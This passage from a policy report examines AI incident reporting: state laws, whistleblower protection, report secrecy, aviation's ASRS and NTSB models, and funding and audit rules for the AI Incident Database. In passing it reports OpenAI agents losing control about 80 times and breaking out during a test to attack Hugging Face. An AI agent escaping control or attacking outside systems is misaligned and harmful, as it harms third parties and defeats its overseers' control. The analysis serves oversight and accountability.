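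Events have also matched ARI's description more closely. The public learned of the roughly 80 losses of control from the attorney general's lawsuit, not from a report to the emergency office. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

California's SB 53 does not require outside audits. An earlier bill by its author, state senator Scott Wiener, would have required yearly third-party audits of safety practices, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's final law also omits audits, according to MultiState. In 2026, Illinois passed what KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls the first US law to require third-party safety auditors. An audit of safety practices could reveal an unreported incident, but only if the auditor looked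 for one.

The EU has stronger powers. The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and can evaluate the model itself, but it doesn't have to do either after an incident. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation. For high-risk systems, the provider investigates, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Neither state law has a similar rule.

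#### What a federal law could change

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of September 2026, according to Mission Local. If Congress or a federal agency creates a reporting duty, it could replace the state ones. Both states allow their offices to let developers comply with a federal rule instead, if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

If a federal rule replaced state reporting, New York would still require developers to send it a copy of every incident report they file under that rule. California has no such requirement, so its emergency office could stop learning about incidents, even at nearby companies. Neither state requires the substitute rule to include any checking, so the effect on verification would depend on whether the federal agency had the power and staff to investigate.

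### Employees who know what was left out

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has failed to report an incident. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a danger or a violation, and from making them sign contracts that prevent such disclosures.

The protection is strong for those it covers. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

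But the law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the Assembly's analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection. An engineer who runs training jobs and happens to see an agent break out might not qualify.

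SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for employees outside the safety team, so "illusion" goes too far. That law protects employees who report violations, including violations of SB 53, but an incident below the reporting threshold may not involve a violation. Suppose an engineer outside the safety team had told the attorney general in July that OpenAI's agents were attacking another company. If OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, it did not break SB 53 by staying silent, and the engineer would have had to point to some other law. A member of the safety team could have relied on the danger itself, but only by showing reasonable cause to believe that it was specific, substantial and the result of a catastrophic risk. A narrow definition of an incident therefore weakens protection for people who might reveal the events it excludes.

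The special protection applies only to disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. This part of the law would not obviously help someone in the position of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI reportedly fired.

New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own.

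### Should the reports be secret?

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's stated reason is that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". A report on how an agent escaped might describe a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed. It might also reveal to competitors how a company trains its models.

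The other argument for secrecy is that it makes companies more candid by easing the fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes. But the state laws give companies less reassurance than they seem to, because neither bars officials from using a report against the company that wrote it. California's emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. A cautious lawyer would still advise the company to say little in its reports, which the public would not see.

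Secrecy also prevents most outside checks. Outsiders cannot trace a sample of the reports back to the evidence or look for known incidents that are missing. For example, if a company in OpenAI's position reported an attack on Hugging Face to the state, Hugging Face could not read the report. A developer could give officials a milder account than it gave its investors, and only the officials could notice.

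The yearly summaries won't provide the missing information. California's first is due in 2027 and will contain only "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed. An editor at the AIID won't be able to tell whether the incidents it lists are already in the database. If it lists none, there may have been no qualifying incidents, or companies may not have reported them.

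SB 53 takes a more open approach to the safety plans that large developers must publish. A company can redact a plan to protect trade secrets or security, but it has to describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The same rule could apply to incident reports once the company has fixed the flaw. Security and trade secrets are good reasons to delay a report or remove technical details, but much weaker reasons to withhold the company's name and the date of an incident that has already been in the news.

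## How should an incident database be run and audited?

US aviation has learned from confidential incident reports for fifty years, largely because NASA, which receives the reports, cannot punish anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes with the manufacturer's help but does not let the manufacturer write the findings. Neither arrangement could be copied directly for AI, but both deal with conflicts of interest that AI incident databases have barely begun to address.

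### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control instruction on the way into Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. NASA's *ASRS*, a short history of the reporting system set up after the crash, explains that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the airlines had no way to share such warnings with each other.

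In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme and offered to waive most penalties for people who used it. Linda Connell, a later director of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), told General Aviation News (2012) that nobody sent in a report. Pilots would not confess to an agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, since NASA had no power over pilots and wanted the data for its research on human error. ASRS opened in April 1976, and the FAA paid for data collection and analysis.

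A pilot's name and contact details go on a detachable strip. A NASA analyst may phone the pilot with questions before sending the strip back, and keeps no copy. NASA also removes the names of other people and companies.

Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, distinguishes two kinds of protection. Use immunity means that the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. Transactional immunity shields the person who reported from a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the current conditions for this second kind:

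- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record that a violation occurred, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence. Neither kind of immunity covers crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of either to the authorities with the names attached.

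The FAA narrowed transactional immunity in 1979 after a dispute over whether it should exist. Reynard, who directed ASRS, thought the broader version would eventually have ended the programme. He believed a reporting system could perhaps work without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

#### Why the counts are not rates

ASRS received about 297,000 reports in its first 19 years, or roughly 16,000 a year. By 2023 it had more than two million, an average of about 60,000 a year after that first period. Because people choose whether to report, this increase doesn't mean that flying became four times as dangerous. The immunity also affects who reports. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed the mistake has more reason to file than one who is sure nobody saw it. NASA itself warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample.

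Analysts also may not check a report with anyone except the person who sent it. A second reviewer makes sure the record is complete, but it remains one person's account.

NASA did try to measure rates, starting a project in 1997 to survey aviation workers regularly about what they had experienced, including those who would never have filed a report. According to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the design was appropriate, but the project never met its goals and NASA curtailed it in 2007. The AI databases have no equivalent survey.

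### How the crash investigator uses manufacturers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. It could not do this without engineers from the companies involved. NTSB's *The Party System* describes how it brings them in as "parties":

1. The NTSB decides which organisations can take part, apart from the FAA, which has a legal right to join aviation investigations. It admits only people with technical expertise and bars anyone in a legal role.
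2. The parties' experts help to gather facts. They check the NTSB's factual reports for accuracy, and the NTSB puts these reports in a public file.
3. NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties, who may submit their own proposed findings. Those go into the public file too.
4. The board debates the final report at a public meeting, during which the parties may not communicate with it.

NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024) also limits what the parties may say in public. A manufacturer may tell reporters how many of its vehicles are in service, but not that its equipment played no harmful role or that the crew acted wrongly. A similar rule would have barred Uber from blaming the human in its test car while an investigation was open.

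Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) found in *Safety in the Skies* that the party system works well in most cases, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or seem to damage it. A manufacturer's engineers know more about the product than the investigators do, and could explain some parts of it more fully than others. Publishing the factual reports and each party's proposed findings at least lets outsiders compare them.

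In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI largely controlled the scope and the records. The NTSB controls both in its own investigations. A nonprofit database lacks the NTSB's legal powers, but it can still separate checking facts from deciding what they mean, as the NTSB does.

| Conflict | What aviation does | A similar problem in AI |
|---|---|---|
| People fear that a report will be used to punish them | An agency without enforcement powers receives it and removes the names | California's emergency office may pass a developer's report to other state agencies |
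| A company keeps useful warnings to itself | A national system shares them with the whole industry | OpenAI had not published its full count of lost control |
| The company that knows most also wants to avoid blame | It helps to establish facts but does not write the findings | OpenAI could redact the METR report and comment on drafts |
| A funder has an interest in the contents | The FAA pays for ASRS but cannot learn who reported | Companies that sell AI governance products sponsor the AIID |

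### Who runs and funds the AIID?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists three voting board members on its About page. Patrick Hall teaches at George Washington University, is affiliated with AI risk consultancies and is a leading contributor of incident reports. Heather Frase heads Veraitech and advises on AI testing. Kristian Hammond, a professor at Northwestern University, founded a research centre with money from Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing organisation. The Digital Safety Research Institute, which supplies four of the database's engineers, is part of the related UL Research Institutes.

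McGregor, one of the AIID's two incident editors, is also its executive director and a director at the Digital Safety Research Institute, and he wrote the appeal for corporate sponsors. He may therefore rule on entries about sponsors while also raising money from them. Small nonprofits often combine roles in this way, and there is no evidence that McGregor has favoured a sponsor. But the About page contains no rule about who should decide when an entry concerns a sponsor or an editor's other employer.

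The page links to the organisation's tax return, which is more than many projects offer. But it shows sponsors mainly as logos, under headings such as "Organization Founding Sponsor" and "In-Kind Sponsors", without amounts or dates. The tax return doesn't supply these details, because US charities generally don't have to make donors' names public.

Some of the page is also out of date. In July 2026 it still described Helen Toner, an emeritus member of the AIID's board, as a member of OpenAI's board, which she left in November 2023. The mistake probably did little harm, because emeritus members have no role in governing the AIID. But if the page still lists a conflict of interest more than two years after it ended, it could also omit a new one.

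#### The Trustible deal

On 26 January 2026, Trustible (2026), a company that sells software for managing AI risk, announced that it was leading the AIID's first group of corporate sponsors. Trustible's customers can see AIID reports in its software and receive alerts about new incidents involving AI systems or suppliers they use. Trustible and the AIID will also do joint research and publish the findings. Trustible promises that it will have "no role" in editorial decisions and will not influence which incidents the database logs or how it evaluates them.

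That is the right promise, but the announcement gives no way to check it. It doesn't state how much Trustible pays, how long the deal lasts or what happens if either side breaks the terms. McGregor's appeal that month also offered sponsors input into the database's development, which is compatible with the promise if the input concerns software features. But features and editorial decisions can be hard to separate. If a sponsor asked for a field that ranked suppliers by number of incidents, adding it would make the database more useful for selling risk software, even if editors never changed an entry.

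Trustible would also benefit from more incidents and more alarming ones, since each alert reminds customers why they bought the product. McGregor says in the announcement that linking Trustible's recommendations to real harms helps answer "why spend money on AI governance?" An auditor should therefore look for exaggerated entries as well as missing ones.

### What the OECD discloses

The OECD gets most of its money from member governments, so AIM depends less on companies than the AIID does, though governments have their own interests in AI. The OECD names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as a supporter on its methodology page but doesn't say how much it gave.

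The OECD is more open about its methods. But its warning that it does not verify what is in AIM refers to "third-party information", meaning news articles. An OpenAI model summarizes those articles, and its summary can be wrong even when the article is accurate. The OECD's own software would have introduced that error, so a disclaimer about news articles does little to address it.

AIM also needs a public record of changes. The OECD is using its current method to relabel incidents from before November 2024, which should make the data more consistent. But a chart of 2023 incidents downloaded in January may then differ from one downloaded in June, and a researcher would have trouble working out why.

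### Eight rules for an incident database

The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, not research findings.

| Rule | In practice | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each funder | Nobody provides more than 20% of the budget, including free labour | One sponsor can threaten to close the database by leaving |
| Disclose interests | Publish each funder's name, amount and contract dates, and editors' other jobs; review the page every three months | Readers miss a conflict or see one that has ended |
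| Recuse | Editors don't decide on entries about their own employers, clients or funders | An editor protects an income, perhaps unconsciously |
| Use two people for contested entries | Both must agree before the database rejects, merges or downgrades one | One person's habits or mistakes decide the outcome |
| Log changes | List every correction, merger and removal, with the reason and who asked for it | Entries disappear quietly |
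| Offer a right of reply | Companies and harmed people can add a dated response, but can't block an entry | Editors miss facts that only insiders know |
| Allow appeals | Somebody who wasn't involved in the decision rules on it within 30 days | Editors judge their own mistakes |
| Commission outside audits | Publish error rates and estimates of missing cases every year | Nobody inside looks for the errors |

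The funding limit has to include free labour, because otherwise the AIID would appear less dependent on the Digital Safety Research Institute than it is. A small database may be unable to meet a 20% limit at first. Until it can, it should ask its largest funders to commit for several years and pay in advance, so that they can't withhold the next payment over an entry they dislike.

Banning every funder with a stake would be simpler but would leave few funders. ASRS has depended on FAA money since it began, even though the FAA has a strong interest in what pilots report. The FAA stated in its 2021 circular that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. But a database editor has more discretion than a NASA analyst who removes names, so an incident database needs more rules to separate the funding from the work.

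Recusal would be awkward at the AIID, which has only two incident editors. If McGregor stepped aside from entries about sponsors, Atherton would decide them alone, breaking the two-person rule. The database needs a few outside reviewers for these cases. The AIID issued 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, so if one entry in 20 were contested, the reviewers would have only about seven cases in three months.

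A right of reply should work like the NTSB's treatment of manufacturers. The company can correct a date or product name and publish its own explanation beside the entry, but the editors decide what the entry says. Few developers and deployers have formally responded to AIID incidents so far, so editors should publish without waiting for a reply and record that they asked for one. People who were harmed should have the same right, because otherwise only organisations with a press office would use it. An editor may need to remove a victim's name quickly, but the log can record the removal without repeating the name.

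Appeals would also produce useful data for auditors. If sponsors won half their appeals and other companies won a tenth, an auditor would know to start by reviewing the appeals that sponsors won.

Volunteers can't introduce all of this at once. They should start with disclosure and a change log, which take little work and let outsiders do some of the checking.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

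Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits to look for misreporting, misclassification and entries that don't meet a database's own criteria. These checks cover only existing entries, so an audit also has to look for missing events.

Auditors will also need access to data that isn't public. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC kept its contributors' details private and gave its data on harm only to premium members. An auditor needs to know who contributed what to test whether one contributor dominates a database.

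Auditors of AI incident databases could borrow part of their method from aviation. A table published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) rates controls on 12 US aviation safety databases, including ASRS, as absent, partial or fully present. The controls include management review of data before entry, checks for completeness, and procedures to find and correct errors. A similar table for AI databases would take little work to make. But a database with good procedures can still have bad data, so an audit should also publish measured error rates.

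Neither the organisation that runs the database nor its sponsors should choose the auditor. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. METR's investigators had a similar worry about their future access to AI companies. A national audit office can audit government data. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a later review with the same title as the 2009 one, examined the FAA's safety data for Congress and found that not all airlines and aviation workers took part in the voluntary programmes.

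Private databases have no equivalent of Congress, but a workable arrangement could look like this:

1. Every funder adds a fixed 5% to its contribution, which goes into an audit fund that a university or foundation holds.
2. A panel of people who use the data, such as statisticians, insurers and victims' representatives, chooses the auditor through an open competition. Nobody on the panel may work for the database or its funders.
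3. The auditor serves one three-year term, which the panel can't renew, and receives each year's fee in advance.
4. The auditor publishes the results directly. The database can reply, but can't edit or delay them.
5. The next audit checks whether the database corrected the errors.

The panel's members would have interests too. An insurer, for example, might want more detail about expensive losses. But the members' interests would differ, and no member could choose the auditor alone.

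The amount of work should be manageable. If an auditor traced 300 entries to their sources and searched for 200 outside events, at an hour each, that would take 500 hours, or about three months for one person. Having a second person check the doubtful cases would add to that. Databases could share an auditor, which would also make their error rates easier to compare.

### What researchers have proposed

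Good rules can't make a database complete if companies never disclose the incidents. The policy brief that GovAI published in September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, is mainly about that problem. After the Hugging Face attack, Kara recommended that lawmakers:

1. require companies to report near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
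4. require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to their source;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out "safe harbours", meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second and fifth recommendations fit the Hugging Face case especially well, because the attack happened during a test and OpenAI was late to copy the agents' message board. The third would be the largest change, because a company could no longer decide whether to invite investigators. It would help only if the law also let someone other than the company set the scope of the investigation, as the NTSB does in its investigations.

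Agarwal and Nene's nine recommendations deal more with the databases themselves. Besides audits, they want standard categories, compatible data fields, protocols for sharing data, rules that require or encourage reporting, and automatic reporting from AI applications. They also propose separate databases for individual sectors, a larger role for developing countries, and campaigns to publicize the databases. Automatic reporting could reduce the dependence on a few contributors, but if developers wrote the reporting software, they would still have a conflict of interest because they would decide what triggered a report.

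Wei and Heim identify seven choices that any designer of an incident reporting system has to make: the goal, who reports to whom, which type of incident to cover, whether to include near misses, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the person reporting is anonymous, and what happens afterwards. The goal affects the other six. A system for learning needs people to admit mistakes, which a system for accountability may punish, so Wei and Heim found few systems that try to do both. They don't recommend a single system, and suggest that governments may need more than one.

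Wei and Heim both began their work at GovAI, which partly funded it. Readers shouldn't treat the two publications as fully independent where they agree, such as on the value of near misses.

### Should companies that report get legal protection?

Fear of liability is a common reason for not reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. The survey only recorded what doctors said they would do, but the result fits the FAA's experience in 1975. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* supports safe harbours for AI developers. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participated in good faith.

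The case against a safe harbour is that a company could report an incident mainly to protect itself. California's lawsuit quotes OpenAI's admissions. If a broad safe harbour had covered them, the state would have had to prove the same facts from other sources, many of which OpenAI controls.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a model for a narrower safe harbour. It protects people who quickly report inadvertent violations, but excludes crimes and accidents. An AI safe harbour could likewise cover near misses and exclude events that harmed somebody. It could keep the report out of enforcement cases but leave the underlying logs available to investigators and victims. A company that left out something important, as Cruise did, would lose the protection.

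Under those terms, OpenAI would probably not have been protected for the Hugging Face attack, because it affected another company. OpenAI might have had some protection for losses of control that stayed inside its own systems. Protection would be most useful in those cases, because outsiders know least about them.

Pilots are a better comparison for AI companies' employees than for the companies themselves, so the case for protecting employees is stronger. ASRS mainly protects individuals, who have little to gain from breaking a rule by accident. A company, however, may save money by testing a model less carefully, so protecting it from penalties could encourage the behaviour that caused the incident.

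### Compulsory or voluntary?

Compulsory reporting can change behaviour as well as produce data. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The definition of a reportable breach also matters. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thief had stolen the encryption key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

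Voluntary reports can be more informative than compulsory ones. Reynard thought that compulsory systems produced more reports but often superficial ones, because people worried about how the authorities would use them. But companies may not join a voluntary system. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, modelled on ASRS, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Unions also helped to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and AI workers have almost no unions.

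Most proposals therefore combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, but they disagree about near misses. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a plan that would make reports compulsory for deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons materials, and voluntary for near misses. GovAI wants reports of near misses to be compulsory too. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI as a "security-critical" sector, like nuclear power and aviation, and creating a legal duty to report incidents after a model's release. A regime that began only at release would not have covered most of the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

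GovAI is right that companies should have to report some near misses, but requiring them to report every one would be unworkable. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that rate, an office that received 10 reports of harm a year could receive 3,000 of near misses. The law could instead list a few events that a company can recognise without predicting a catastrophe, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to a computer. Companies and employees could report the rest voluntarily to a body that can't punish them.

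### One database or several?

Having too many incident reporting systems and databases can be a burden. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate one another. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIID and AIAAIC have only six compatible data fields, which makes it hard to combine the two databases.

But a single database would be easier for interested parties to influence than several. If it left out a category of incident because its largest funder objected or a government wanted it kept quiet, there might be no other list to reveal the gap. Estimating how many incidents are missing also works best with several lists that have different sources.

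The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents large AI developers, argues for another kind of separation, between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, because they serve different purposes. This is consistent with Wei and Heim's point about conflicting goals. The separation could also suit the forum's members, if companies shared the useful details with one another while regulators and the public received only brief reports. Requiring every detailed warning to eventually reach a public body in some form would reduce that risk.

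A shared reporting service that forwards reports to several separate databases would avoid much of the duplication. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes reports about oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and forwards each to the right agency. The shared service couldn't be the only place that takes reports, though. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. Companies that sell AI products would therefore have to pass on the complaints they receive.

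A proposal published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would combine compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with governments, companies and nonprofits using a common standard. Frase, who co-wrote it, is now on the AIID's board, and the AIID would benefit from such a system. Its users would benefit too, as long as the databases remained independent in practice. Frase and McGregor both belong to the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, so even the AIID and AIM have people in common. A database built from insurance claims or hospital records, with different editors and funders, would be a better check on either of them than another collection of news stories.
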